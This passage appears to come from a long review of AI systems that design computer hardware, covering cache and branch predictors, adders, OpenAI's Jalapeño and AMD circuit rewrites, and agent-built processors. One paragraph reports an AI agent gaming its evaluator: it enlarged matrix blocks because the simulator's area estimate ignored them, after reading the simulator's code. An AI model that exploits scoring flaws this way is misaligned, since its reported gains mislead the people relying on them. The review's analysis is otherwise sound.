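Both prefetchers combine several known methods of spotting patterns. In the second-level prefetcher, four methods suggest data to fetch, and a control circuit estimates how many cycles each fetch would save or waste. The circuit then puts the data in the second-level or last-level cache, or drops the request. This design takes up 22.5% less area than SPP+PPF and is faster on average. Both prefetchers' leads were larger on the held-out recordings than on those used in the search, so they don't come from overfitting. The comparison doesn't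 include BertiGO.

The starting design strongly affected the result. The search made small repairs to Mockingjay and gained about half a percent, but when it started from LRU it found a different method and gained more. Kypriotis and colleagues conclude that a mature starting design favors refinement, while a simple one leaves more room for exploration. Neither is always better, since their best first-level prefetcher evolved from AMPM, a mature design.

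People also steered the search that started from LRU. The first attempts kept ranking lines by predicted time to reuse, as Mockingjay does, so the researchers banned that method in the prompt. The search then turned to ranking lines by how many cycles the processor would lose if it had to fetch them again. Misses that memory handles at the same time delay the processor less than the same number handled one after another, so some lines are more worth keeping than others. Human designers had published a policy based on this idea in 2006. The evolved version adds new signals, such as how busy each part of main memory is.

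The evolved policy's lead over Mockingjay depends on the Google recordings. Without them, Mockingjay is 6.4% faster than LRU on one core and the evolved policy is 5.7% faster. On Google's programs, both are slower than LRU on one core, the evolved policy by 1.3% and Mockingjay by 9.5%. The evolved policy has the best average because it avoids Mockingjay's large losses on those programs.

For branch prediction, the team set a different goal, IPC per watt. The search started from TAGE-SC-L, a leading human design that looks up the recent history of branches in 64 kilobytes of tables. It ended with a much simpler type of predictor called a perceptron, which uses eight tables of 1,024 small numbers, or weights. For each branch, the predictor takes one weight from each table and calculates

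y = w₀ + s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ + … + s₇w₇

Each s is +1 if a particular earlier branch was taken and −1 if it wasn't. If y is positive, the processor predicts that the program will take the branch. After a wrong or uncertain prediction, the predictor changes each weight by one in the direction that would have helped.

The new predictor keeps 97.62% of TAGE-SC-L's IPC with 10.58% of its area. That area covers only the predictor, a small part of the processor. Power for the whole processor fell by 4.62%, so IPC per watt rose by about 2.4%. TAGE-SC-L has 64 kilobytes of tables, so a fairer comparison is MPP, a human-designed perceptron predictor with 8 kilobytes. The evolved predictor is 15% smaller than MPP but 0.43% slower. It was slightly faster than MPP on the recordings used in the search and 0.7% slower on the held-out ones, which suggests some overfitting. The evolved predictor is on the Pareto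 frontier, but it doesn't dominate MPP or TAGE-SC-L.

### What a policy costs to build

Championships limit storage because it is easy to count, but storage is a poor guide to a policy's overall hardware requirements. In *CACHEFIT*, Aslrousta, Mhapsekar and colleagues (2026) estimated these requirements for several human policies with a circuit model for a 5-nanometer process. SHiP++, an improved SHiP, needs 20 kilobytes of storage, compared with 36 for Hawkeye. But after reading its tables, SHiP++ takes another 286 picoseconds to pick a line, the second-longest such delay among the human policies after Mockingjay's 357 picoseconds.

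Mockingjay also uses twice the storage of LRU and nearly three times the static power, for an IPC only 0.6% higher on the SPEC CPU2017 programs in this study. A chip company might reasonably decide that the gain doesn't justify the extra storage and power. According to Aslrousta and colleagues, the newest family of replacement policies that anyone has confirmed in a real chip is RRIP, from 2010. The records that AI systems are trying to beat, set by human-designed policies, therefore also come from simulation.

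Aslrousta's team then included these overheads in the score used by a language-model search. Starting from a human policy called MPPPB, the search removed 58.9% of the transistors and raised IPC by 1.1%. The new version is at least as good as MPPPB on every overhead and speed measure in the study, though Mockingjay and SHiP++ are still slightly faster. Most of the speed gain came from a single program, cactuBSSN. Kypriotis and colleagues had excluded that program from their work because its sensitivity to the replacement policy disappeared in longer simulations. The transistor saving is therefore more convincing than the speed gain.

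### Hardware knowledge or skillful search

An AI system could produce all of these policies without understanding processors, by trying enough changes and keeping the ones that scored well. Whether it understands them matters for a new kind of processor, which may not have a fast, accurate simulator to guide the search.

The Harvard-led benchmark *ArchEval v0.5* tests this by reducing the agent's access to the simulator. It presents each of its 20 design problems, from cache policies to AI chips, at three levels of support. With full support, the agent can submit designs repeatedly and see their scores. At the second level, it gets the simulator's source code but must set up its own experiments, and the first valid official score ends the session. At the third, it gets only a description of the programs and the design limits, and must predict its design's performance before submitting it.

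The table shows average performance relative to each problem's baseline, with the share of problems on which the agent beat the baseline in parentheses.

| Model | Full support | Simulator code only | No simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.74 (85%) | 1.88 (95%) | 1.21 (65%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.68 (85%) | 1.90 (85%) | 0.61 (25%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.75 (85%) | 1.32 (60%) | 0.72 (35%) |
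| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.00 (60%) | 0.73 (35%) | 0.45 (30%) |

With full support, three of the models did about equally well. Without a simulator, only GPT-5.5 stayed above the baseline. Many of the baselines are standard designs such as LRU, so a score above 1 doesn't mean the agent beat the best human design. Each figure comes from a single run per problem, and newer models have since been released.

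Five of the problems differed only in how a group of chips had to exchange data. GPT-5.5 changed its communication method to suit the task, while the other three models always chose the ring method. This suggests that GPT-5.5 used some knowledge of hardware. But like the other models, it predicted performance poorly. It wrote a working performance model for 18 of the 20 problems, yet its ranking of designs typically had an agreement of only 0.20 with the simulator's, where 1 is a perfect match.

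The benchmark's team also had another language model judge which of 72 submissions that involved writing policy code contained new ideas. It found only one, a GPT-5.5 cache policy that chose lines to evict almost at random and reached 91% of LRU's performance.

In *Do AI Agents Understand Computer Architecture?*, a Microsoft Research study from September 2026, Sharan, Chirkov and Abbasloo varied what an AI agent knew about a chip design task while keeping the simulator and the possible designs the same. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to choose 15 settings for an AI chip, such as the number of cores and the size of each cache, so that the chip would run nine matrix multiplications as fast as possible within a fixed area. In some runs, they gave the agent the real names of the settings and measurements. In others, they called the settings x0 to x14, scaled them all from 0 to 1, and presented the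 task as a mathematical problem. In half of the conditions, a second copy of the model acted as a critic and commented on the search after each turn.

| Names shown | Critic | Average time of each run's best design (microseconds) | Simulations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 718.9 | 58 |
| Yes | Yes | 744.2 | 128 |
| No | Yes | 781.0 | 151 |
| No | No | 819.9 | 194 |

Without a critic, the agent that saw the names found designs that were 12.3% faster on average than those of the agent without names, and it used 70% fewer simulations, so knowing what the settings meant clearly helped. The critic helped only the agent without names, and Sharan and colleagues suggest that knowledge and criticism can partly replace each other. On average, the critic recovered less than 40% of the gap between the two agents. The researchers write that it recovered most of the gap, but this is true only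 of the best single designs (719 microseconds with the critic and 750 without, compared with 710 for the agent with names). There were only five or six runs per condition, and the researchers say the question in their title remains open. They suspect that the problem was too easy, because many designs were almost equally good.

The best design was also 5.4% faster than a simulated Nvidia H200. But the agent tuned it for nine calculations, while the H200 has to run many kinds of software, so Sharan and colleagues don't present the design as a better chip.

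Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) also found, in *MicroEvo*, that a language model's knowledge can speed up a search. Their system used a language model to tune processor settings, and it searched up to 10.6 times as efficiently as NSGA-II, a standard evolutionary method that uses no knowledge of hardware. The language model tended to change related settings together, which matters because a larger queue of waiting instructions, for example, may be useless unless the processor also fetches instructions faster. The study compared MicroEvo with other search programs, not with processors that people had tuned.

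The Microsoft agent's notes contain some real hardware reasoning. It guessed that the caches were larger than necessary, shrank them to make room for more cores, saw one calculation slow down and abandoned the idea. Its largest improvement is harder to interpret. The agent noticed that the simulator's area estimate didn't depend on the shape of the blocks in which the chip multiplies matrices, so it made the blocks larger without increasing the estimated area. On a real chip, larger blocks would probably need more wiring and storage. The agent had also read the simulator's source code. If the agent without names couldn't do the same, some of the 12.3% advantage came from knowledge of the simulator rather than of hardware.

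## AI rewrites of circuits in commercial chips

Engineers who rewrite a circuit for a commercial chip have a better evaluator than the simulator that the Microsoft agent exploited, because a synthesis tool counts the area of every cell. Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and AMD have adopted AI-designed or AI-edited circuits for commercial chips. The circuits are small and many do arithmetic, but the baselines are often designs that experienced engineers had already optimized.

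### How an adder handles carries

Nvidia's PrefixRL, the learning system that designs adders, was an early example. Binary addition works like addition on paper, with each column adding two digits and any carry from the column to its right. In 0111 + 0001, the rightmost column produces a carry, which passes through the next two columns. In a simple adder, each column must wait for the carry from the column to its right, so a 64-bit addition can take 63 steps.

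Faster adders work out in advance what each column will do with a carry. For input bits a and b, a column generates a carry if both bits are 1 (g = a AND b) and passes on an incoming carry if exactly one is 1 (p = a XOR b). Two neighboring groups of columns combine by the rule

(g, p) ∘ (g′, p′) = (g OR (p AND g′), p AND p′)

where (g, p) describes the left group and (g′, p′) the right one. The combined group sends out a carry if the left group generates one, or if the right group generates one and the left group passes it on.

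The circuit can apply this rule to pairs of groups in any sequence, as long as the columns stay in order. A prefix graph shows the chosen sequence, with one node for each use of the rule. In a four-bit adder, a chain needs three nodes and three steps, because each node after the first uses the previous node's result. Combining the two left columns and the two right columns at the same time, then joining the results, takes four nodes but only two steps.

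For 64 bits, the choices are much further apart:

| 64-bit adder | Nodes | Depth (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Serial chain | 63 | 63 |
| Sklansky | 192 | 6 |
| Kogge–Stone | 321 | 6 |

Kogge–Stone, a design from 1973, works in six rounds. Each column combines with the group one place to its right, then two places, then four, and so on up to 32. The rounds need 63, 62, 60, 56, 48 and 32 nodes, for a total of 321. The design has about five times as many nodes as the chain and less than a tenth of the depth.

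Depth is only a rough guide to speed. The Sklansky adder has the same depth as Kogge–Stone and far fewer nodes, but some of its nodes have to drive up to 32 others, which is slow unless the circuit includes extra amplifying cells. Kogge–Stone avoids this but needs many long wires. The best adder depends on the cells available and the speed the chip needs.

### What PrefixRL learned to change

*PrefixRL* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2022) trained a program to edit these graphs. The program starts from a serial chain or a Sklansky graph, and each move adds or deletes one node. If a move leaves another node without an input, the software adds the missing node. A 64-bit adder has 1,953 optional positions for nodes, so there are up to 2¹⁹⁵³ graphs, though many break the rules.

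After each move, an open-source synthesis tool builds the circuit for four target speeds, resizing cells and adding amplifiers as needed. The reward has two parts:

r = (reduction in area, reduction in delay)

The program learns to predict savings in area and delay separately, then picks the move with the best weighted total. The team trained agents with 15 different weightings, from mainly saving area to mainly reducing delay, and the agents together produced a frontier of designs. Synthesizing one 64-bit adder took up to 36 seconds on average. At that rate, 100,000 moves would take about six weeks, so the team ran 192 synthesis processes in parallel.

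At equal delay, the 64-bit adders used up to 30.2% less area than earlier designs, including Kogge–Stone, Sklansky and the results of other search programs. At 32 bits, the largest saving was 16.0%. Nvidia's quoted 25% saving for a 64-bit adder is relative to the adder that an industry-standard design tool produces for the same speed. Roy and colleagues trained some agents with open-source tools and a 45-nanometer cell library. Those agents' adders could still beat a commercial tool's on both area and delay in an 8-nanometer industrial library, so the improvement didn't depend on one manufacturing process.

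Running synthesis during the search was important. The team also trained agents on a simple formula for area and delay, and these agents beat simulated annealing on that formula. But the agents' circuits became much worse after synthesis. Similarly, AlphaChip's proxy cost did not predict timing well.

PrefixRL scores designs without counting power, because simulating it for every candidate would have taken too long. It also treats all the input bits as arriving at the same time. In a multiplier, the final adder usually receives its middle columns last, so the best adder for a multiplier may have a different structure.

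Nvidia reported in 2022 that its Hopper GPU design, used in the H100, contained nearly 13,000 instances of AI-designed circuits. People decided which circuits to optimize and what counted as an improvement, and AI agents chose the graphs that define the circuits' structure. The adders are a convincing win over human designs on area and delay, because the baselines were strong and included decades of published research, but they are a very small part of a chip.

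In 2025, AlphaEvolve, the Google system behind ArchAgent, made a smaller contribution. According to Google DeepMind's white paper, it removed unnecessary bits from the code of an already optimized arithmetic circuit in the matrix multiplication unit of a TPU. TPU designers checked that the circuit still worked correctly, and Google included the change in an upcoming chip. The edit showed that a language model could make a correct change to production code, but it probably didn't make the chip any smaller, because the white paper reports that the synthesis tools independently found the same improvement later in the process.

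### The rewritten circuits in Jalapeño

OpenAI's work on Jalapeño went further, because the models also changed how the circuits divided their work between clock cycles. 雷峰网's *OpenAI 联手 AMD，在旗舰 GPU 中抠出 14% 物理极限*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's November announcement, lists the circuits involved. They include the vector unit's circuits for floating-point addition and multiplication, number conversion and special functions, and the matrix unit's circuits for low-precision dot products, which multiply pairs of numbers and add up the results.

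The models tried different logic for the same calculation, moved work between pipeline stages, let several operations share hardware, and reduced the data stored between stages. One new multiplier used about 15% less standard-cell area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. A new adder was also about 15% smaller but still took two cycles.

雷峰网 uses a dot product of 16 pairs of 8-bit integers to show why the position of a register matters. Each multiplication gives a 16-bit product. Adding the products one after another takes 15 steps, but adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, takes four layers. Both versions need 15 additions. If a clock cycle ends partway through, the circuit has to store everything it has calculated so far:

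| Where the register goes | Numbers to store | Bits each | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| After multiplication | 16 | 16 | 256 |
| After layer 1 | 8 | 17 | 136 |
| After layer 2 | 4 | 18 | 72 |
| After layer 3 | 2 | 19 | 38 |

Moving the register from just after the multiplication to after the second layer of addition saves 184 bits of storage. But the multiplication and both layers of addition must then finish within the first clock cycle, or the chip has to run more slowly. Synthesis tools mostly keep registers where the RTL puts them, so they explore fewer of these options than a model that can rewrite the code.

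Floating-point arithmetic is harder to rearrange because it rounds after each step. Suppose a circuit keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the second 4 is lost in the same way. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A smaller circuit that adds in a different order may therefore give different answers.

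Overall, OpenAI estimates that the models' changes reduced standard-cell area by about 13% in the vector unit and 10% in the matrix unit. In August, it had given SemiAnalysis the same figure for the matrix unit but 8% for the vector unit (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026, *OpenAI Jalapeño*). Both vector figures could be right if the 8% covered the whole unit, including memory and other parts that aren't standard cells, but OpenAI hasn't explained the difference.

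Shan and colleagues also report that the AI-assisted blocks had better timing and power than the initial versions. If that is true of every block, the new circuits are better on power, performance and area. OpenAI didn't give the voltage, temperature and manufacturing conditions for this comparison. At Hot Chips, it also showed a 56% improvement over a human baseline for one multiplication circuit, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). On the same slide, the area saving for the whole matrix unit was 10%.

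OpenAI confirmed the changes during bring-up, the first tests of a newly manufactured chip. These tests can show that the circuits give correct results at full speed. The area figures, including the 13% reduction from the original circuits, come from synthesis. Bring-up can't confirm the reduction directly because nobody manufactured a Jalapeño with the original circuits.

### Which models did the work

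Accounts differ on which AI models OpenAI used. 雷峰网 reports that the company began with o3-mini in early 2025, while 凤凰网 names GPT-4o for the same period. o3-mini seems more likely because OpenAI released it in January 2025 as a reasoning model for coding and mathematics, but this is an inference. ServeTheHome mentions only an internal model, which OpenAI used with XLS, an open-source toolkit that turns a description of a calculation into RTL.

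OpenAI reports in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) that earlier generations of its models helped with the design and bring-up of Jalapeño, and that the latest ones are helping to program the finished chip. Shan and colleagues credit models "like GPT 5.6 Sol" with helping to design the chip, but GPT-5.6 Sol can't have helped with the original circuits, because OpenAI sent Jalapeño to be manufactured in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a 2026 model. The area savings in Jalapeño therefore came from models that are now well over a year old.

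### From a smaller block to a smaller chip

OpenAI hasn't published how much of Jalapeño the two units occupy. Suppose the vector unit fills 10% of the chip and the matrix unit fills 30%. The total saving is then

0.10 × 13% + 0.30 × 10% = 4.3%

This assumes that the units consist entirely of standard cells. If standard cells make up only 60% of each unit, the saving falls to about 2.6% of the chip.

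A design team can also use the space for more hardware. In the first case, the two units shrink from 40% of the chip to 35.7%, so the original space would hold about 12% more of them. OpenAI reports that the smaller circuits let it fit more computing power into the chip. More arithmetic hardware helps when the chip processes a user's prompt, which requires a lot of calculation. It helps much less when the chip generates the answer, because the speed at which data arrives from memory is then usually the limit.

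### Checking circuits whose timing has changed

Ordinary equivalence checking compares two circuits register by register, which several of OpenAI's changes make impossible. For example, the multiplier now takes one cycle instead of two. If it receives a new pair of numbers every cycle and the surrounding circuit still reads each result after two cycles, that circuit will read the product of the next pair. The chip will then give the wrong answer even though the multiplication is correct.

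Pauses cause more subtle errors. A two-stage unit can hold a finished result at its output and a half-finished one in the register between the stages. If the next circuit isn't ready to accept data, both results wait. If a model removes the middle register to save area, the new design has no place to store the half-finished result during a pause, and it loses or overwrites data unless it stops accepting inputs. Tests in which data flows without interruption would never reveal this error.

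Sequential equivalence checking is the usual method for such changes. Engineers or their tools look for a relation R between the states of the old circuit, s, and those of the new one, t. The relation has to hold after a reset, and for every permitted input x it has to satisfy

if R(s, t), then R(next(s, x), next′(t, x))

where next and next′ give each circuit's state one cycle later. If the outputs also agree whenever R holds, allowing for any agreed change in delay, the two circuits will behave the same way forever. The checker can ignore combinations of register values that no sequence of inputs could produce. Large circuits have so many possible states that the checker may run out of time, which leaves the question open and doesn't mean that the new circuit is wrong.

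For the AMD project, OpenAI's models used Synopsys design tools to check after each rewrite that the block still behaved as before, and to measure its power, performance and area. According to 雷峰网, OpenAI hasn't disclosed which equivalence checks it ran, how it matched the old and new states, or how many versions the models tried. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the checks fully proved equivalence for every block.

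### The AMD results

OpenAI's models improved the power, performance and area (PPA) of blocks in AMD's flagship GPU by up to 14% over baselines that engineers had refined for years. OpenAI says the two companies made about a year's normal progress in less than five months. AMD included some of the changes in a design it recently sent to be manufactured, and put others into the production files for later versions. AMD also confirmed single-digit percentage gains in key blocks of its next flagship CPU.

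AMD's circuits are a stronger baseline than Jalapeño's. Jalapeño was OpenAI's first chip, so some of its circuits may have had obvious room for improvement. AMD has designed GPUs for two decades, and according to 雷峰网, engineers may work hard for a gain of 1 or 2% late in the development of a mature block. AMD also risked a costly respin by sending the changes to a factory. However, it has a commercial interest in the partnership, because OpenAI agreed in 2025 to deploy six gigawatts of AMD's GPUs.

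A single percentage for PPA could mean several things. A block that uses 5% less power, takes up 5% less area and runs 5% faster has improved by 14% if the measures are multiplied together:

1 − (0.95 × 0.95 / 1.05) = 0.14

A block that is 14% smaller and otherwise unchanged would get the same score. OpenAI hasn't said how it calculated the figure and hasn't published the separate results. "Up to" means 14% is the best result among the blocks, so the average could be much lower.

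Synthesis results can also change during layout. If a model replaces two adders with one shared adder, it saves cells, but data from distant parts of the block must then travel through longer wires and extra switches, which may use up much of the saving. AMD presumably checked this before committing to manufacture, which is an unusually serious step, but its figures are still pre-silicon results. Neither company has reported measurements from finished chips.

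### The PicoRV32 and Ibex benchmark

To compare its models, OpenAI also had them redesign two small open-source RISC-V processors, PicoRV32 and Ibex. In one task, the model received the processor's RTL and tried to make the processor faster. In the other, it had to design the processor from only a written specification and a template for the connections. The test covered 9,881 scored runs with different models, tasks, processors and token budgets (limits on how much text a model can process).

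A design scored zero if it failed the functional checks or took up more than 16 times the original's area. Otherwise, its score depended on how many instructions per cycle it ran on hidden programs and on the clock rate estimated by Yosys, an open-source synthesis tool.

The newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the highest average score for improving existing code on both processors, PicoRV32 and Ibex, using about 112,000 tokens per run. Its average on PicoRV32 was about twice GPT-6 Astra's. All five models in the test scored higher when they designed from a specification than when they edited existing code. GPT-6.2 Astra's normalized average was above 0.7 for PicoRV32 and about 0.75 for Ibex.

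Designing a processor from a specification was easier than modifying an existing one, partly because an existing processor has many parts that depend on one another. A model that adds a pipeline stage has to find and adjust all of them, whereas a model starting from a specification can plan the pipeline from the start. The specification task also had looser requirements, since the models could leave out performance counters and some additional instructions that the original processors support. OpenAI acknowledges that the higher scores therefore don't fully carry over to real products.

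The area limit is also generous, at 16 times the area of PicoRV32. PicoRV32's designers wanted it to be small, not fast, and it needs about four clock cycles for an average instruction. Within that limit, a conventional design that completes nearly one instruction per cycle would be almost four times as fast at the same clock rate. Beating PicoRV32 on speed in this test therefore doesn't show that a design is better than a good human design of the same size, let alone the best one. The benchmark is more useful for comparing models.

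OpenAI plans to tighten the area limit and check timing after layout. It is also working with Synopsys on a model called GPT-Synopsys, trained to operate chip design tools, read their reports and propose the next version of a circuit.

### Jalapeño against Nvidia's chips

The gains OpenAI reports for the whole Jalapeño chip are much larger than the savings in its circuits. The August tests compared it with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 on InferenceX, using three publicly available models, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes that Jalapeño isn't meant for training AI models, so OpenAI still depends on Nvidia and others for that work.

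The table shows peak throughput in tokens per second. The last column multiplies throughput per kilowatt by each chip's rated power to give throughput per chip.

| Model | Nvidia rival | Jalapeño, per kW | Nvidia, per kW | Ratio per kW | Ratio per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 | 44,960 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19,641 | 11,781 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 | 11,862 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

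Jalapeño is rated at 700 watts, compared with 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. It is clearly more efficient, but a single GB300 has higher peak throughput on the two larger models. OpenAI argues that power is the right basis for comparison, which is probably true for a company whose data centers are short of electricity.

However, chips can draw less power than their ratings. Jalapeño drew no more than 550 watts in these tests, and the Nvidia chips may also have drawn less than their ratings. The ratings also exclude processors, switches and other equipment in the rack. Shan and colleagues put a Jalapeño system with 128 chips at roughly 160 kilowatts, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip. Jalapeño also leads in their comparison, which uses the power of the whole installation.

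Jalapeño also responded faster, completing a DeepSeek R1 request in as little as 1.65 seconds, compared with 5.99 for the GB300. The largest advantage OpenAI reports, 104 times the throughput on DeepSeek R1, comes from comparing the systems at the GB300's fastest response speed. At that speed the GB300 processes only 118 tokens per second per kilowatt, about 1% of its peak, so the ratio mostly reflects the GB300's inefficiency there.

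In these tests, both chips generated one token at a time. Nvidia's systems can also use multi-token prediction, in which a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. In a separate comparison on DeepSeek R1, OpenAI used this method on the GB300 but not on Jalapeño. Jalapeño's lead per kilowatt fell from 1.7 to 1.5 times, according to ServeTheHome.

SemiAnalysis, which watched the InferenceX runs in OpenAI's laboratory, confirmed that the chip's answers on a set of math problems were about as accurate as those from Nvidia chips. But OpenAI supplied all the figures, and SemiAnalysis didn't run the full set of tests. There were also no results on AgentX, SemiAnalysis's newer benchmark of long, multi-turn conversations, which is closer to how people use AI agents. Shan and colleagues consider the 8,000-token test much easier to tune for.

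### Vera Rubin as the fairer rival

Shan and colleagues call the comparison with the GB200 and GB300 "somewhat incomplete and unfair" because those chips belong to Nvidia's previous generation, Blackwell. Like Jalapeño, Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system uses HBM4 memory, and its main chip is made with the same 3-nanometer process. Nvidia completed Rubin's design in October 2025, a month before OpenAI completed Jalapeño's. Rubin systems were starting to reach customers in August 2026, when OpenAI had only engineering samples of Jalapeño.

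In figures that Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave published in July, the newer Vera Rubin delivered 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the GB200. That ratio comes from a different test than Jalapeño's 1.9, so the two can't be compared directly.

SemiAnalysis found that Jalapeño produced more output tokens per megawatt than Rubin had in those July results, even though only Rubin used multi-token prediction. The two were about equal on cost. Both systems were at an early stage, and their software was still improving quickly. Jalapeño's throughput more than doubled at some settings in less than two weeks. The Rubin figures were also a month older and came from engineering samples that SemiAnalysis hadn't been allowed to test in the same way.

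The two chips have similar rated efficiency. Jalapeño can perform 13.4 quadrillion low-precision operations per second at 700 watts, or about 19 trillion per watt. A Rubin compute die can perform 17.5 quadrillion at between 900 and 1,150 watts, or 15 to 19 trillion per watt. Jalapeño's advantage in real use would therefore have to come mostly from keeping its circuits busy, which depends on the memory system, the network and the software. A test of both chips in their current versions, using the same models and multi-token prediction on both, would be a much better basis for a record.

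### What people and AI contributed to Jalapeño

People made the decisions that account for most of Jalapeño's efficiency. OpenAI's engineers gave each group of cores its own nearby memory, added a fast network for common exchanges between cores, and used one type of chip for every stage of a request. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI did the core design with some help from Broadcom. In its June announcement, OpenAI (2026) credited Broadcom with the silicon implementation and networking technology, and the manufacturer Celestica with the boards and racks.

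AI may have contributed more to the benchmark results through the software that runs on the chip than through the chip's circuits. Before preparing for the InferenceX tests, OpenAI had no code of its own for the form of attention that DeepSeek R1 uses, a central step in the model's calculations. Its coding agent Codex then wrote that code without help from the company's specialists, according to Shan and colleagues. OpenAI says that its engineers and Codex brought all three models to high performance within two months.

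AI also saved time, though less than OpenAI's headline nine-month schedule might suggest. Brockman credited AI with taking weeks off the schedule, in an interview summarized in *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026). The nine months run from the first RTL to tape-out, while SemiAnalysis counts about 16 months from the first hiring, in mid-2024. Brockman has also said that human designers could have found all of the models' optimizations. OpenAI's experts often recognized a change from their own list, but it was so far down that they would have needed another month to reach it.

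## Whole processors designed by AI agents

For Jalapeño, models rewrote circuits in a chip that people had already planned. In 2026, two startups had AI agents design complete processors. Verkor's agent built a small textbook processor from a one-page specification. Architect Labs' system built an AI chip from a specification by two human architects. In November, the company announced another processor, for which the agents had also chosen the architecture. No factory has made any of the three designs.

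*Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (2023) describes an earlier Chinese project that generated a RISC-V processor in under five hours from examples of correct inputs and outputs. The processor ran Linux and performed about as well as an Intel 80486SX from 1991.

### VerCore: 219 words to a layout in 12 hours

Verkor's Design Conductor runs existing language models as a team of agents with a shared memory and access to chip design tools. Its 219-word instructions for VerCore specified a core that supports the basic 32-bit RISC-V instructions plus multiplication, with a five-stage pipeline that runs instructions in program order and starts at most one per clock cycle. The core had to average no more than 1.5 cycles per instruction, with a target clock rate of 1.6 GHz. The overall goal was the highest possible score on CoreMark, the small benchmark that the Tokyo team also used. Design Conductor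 also received the RISC-V manuals, a compiler and Spike, a trusted software model of the instruction set.

These instructions settled the architecture and much of the microarchitecture. A five-stage pipeline works like an assembly line, with one stage fetching an instruction and the next four decoding it, doing the calculation, accessing memory and storing the result. Up to five instructions are in progress at once, which causes two problems. An instruction may need a result that an earlier one hasn't stored yet, so designers add forwarding circuits that pass the result along directly. And when the program jumps to a new address, the processor has already fetched an instruction that it must discard. Textbooks have included solutions to both problems since the 1980s.

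The agent first wrote a design proposal that described each stage. A second agent traced the multiplier cycle by cycle through seven situations, such as a multiplication next to a branch, and raised two major and three minor concerns. Design Conductor then wrote the RTL for each part and tested the parts separately before joining them.

Next, the agent ran the same programs on the RTL and on Spike and compared every result. In one test, a jump should have skipped the instruction after it, but the processor ran that instruction anyway and stored a number in the wrong register. The agent converted the recording of the circuit's signals into a table, wrote a Python script to find the first mismatch, and traced it back to broken logic for discarding instructions after a jump.

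Once the programs ran correctly, the agent worked on speed. A program's running time is

time = instructions × cycles per instruction / clock rate

Suppose one instruction in five is a branch that changes the program's path, and the processor averages 1.1 cycles per instruction before counting the time lost on these branches. The average rises to 1.1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.5 if each branch wastes two cycles, but only to 1.3 if each wastes one. Deciding branches earlier saves that cycle but puts more logic into one clock cycle, which may force the clock to slow down. The change is worthwhile here as long as the clock rate falls by less than 13%.

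Design Conductor built versions with each penalty through to the final layout instead of estimating which effect would be larger. The version that lost one cycle was the fastest. Krishna and colleagues note that the agent had rediscovered a feature of the original MIPS processor, a classic five-stage design. The agent also chose a fast type of multiplier that wasn't in the instructions.

### The agent's mistakes

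Design Conductor made several mistakes that an experienced engineer would probably have avoided. Its early forwarding circuits often created very long signal paths, a problem it found only when it read the timing reports. Once, when the design missed its clock target, the agent began a major redesign to add pipeline stages before looking for a simpler cause.

It also sometimes treated Verilog, the language it used for the RTL, as ordinary software that runs line by line. At one point it reasoned that a design with fewer lines that depend on each other would have less delay on its slowest path. In hardware, the number of lines has little to do with delay. One line that multiplies two 32-bit numbers creates a much slower circuit than several lines that each combine two bits. Krishna and colleagues blame the mistake on the large amount of software code in the models' training data.

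The timing tool exposed these errors, so they used extra time and computing but did not make the design incorrect. Gaps in the specification were harder for the agent to catch. When the instructions left out the limit of 1.5 cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a processor that was much slower at branches and forwarding. When they included the limit, it added a cycle counter to its own tests. Krishna and colleagues conclude that systems like theirs will still need experienced human architects.

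### How good VerCore is

The final layout reached 1.48 GHz, 7.5% below the target, with a CoreMark score of 3,261. It covers 2,809 square micrometers, not counting caches. Krishna and colleagues compare the score to that of the Celeron SU2300, a budget Intel laptop chip that they date to 2011. The comparison favors VerCore, because CoreMark is small enough to fit in a cache and doesn't use the Celeron's 64-bit or floating-point circuits.

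Dividing the score by the clock rate gives about 2.2 CoreMark iterations per second per megahertz. The developers of Ibex, the small open-source core from OpenAI's benchmark, publish a figure of about 2.5 for one of its smaller versions, and Itoh and Kadomoto's much larger out-of-order core reached 5.61. VerCore's high clock rate makes up for some of the difference, but that rate is partly due to the assumed 7-nanometer process. The process comes from ASAP7, an academic design kit that describes realistic transistors but doesn't match any factory's production line. Verkor would have to redo the layout with a manufacturer's kit before anyone could make the chip.

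The title of Verkor's paper also calls VerCore "Linux-capable", but the specification doesn't require the privileged and atomic instructions that Linux normally needs. The tests named in the paper are much simpler programs, such as CoreMark and MD5, which computes a fingerprint of a file. VerCore shows that an agent can turn a specification into a working layout without help, but it isn't close to a performance record.

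The test may also have been easier than it looks, because the models may have seen open-source RISC-V cores in training. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), Verkor's follow-up paper, acknowledges this common criticism. A newer version of the agent spent about 80 hours designing a less familiar chip, VerTQ. It runs TurboQuant, an algorithm that compresses the data a language model stores about the text it has already processed. There were probably few published TurboQuant circuits to imitate, so VerTQ is better evidence that the agent can design something new.

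Verkor has also tried Design Conductor on the code of a far more complex processor, with 13 stages and out-of-order execution. The agent could find and fix errors in that code, but Krishna and colleagues say that good results on such designs require experienced architects to operate it. They forecast that teams using these systems will finish the most complex chips in three to six months, compared with 18 to 36 now, though Verkor sells the system and so has an interest in a favorable forecast.

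### Redwood: what runs today

Redwood, which Architect Labs announced in August 2026, is a bigger project than VerCore. It is an accelerator, a chip specialized for running AI models, for robots, drones and other devices with limited power. It has a grid of units for matrix and vector arithmetic, a network that connects them, and control hardware that keeps them in use.

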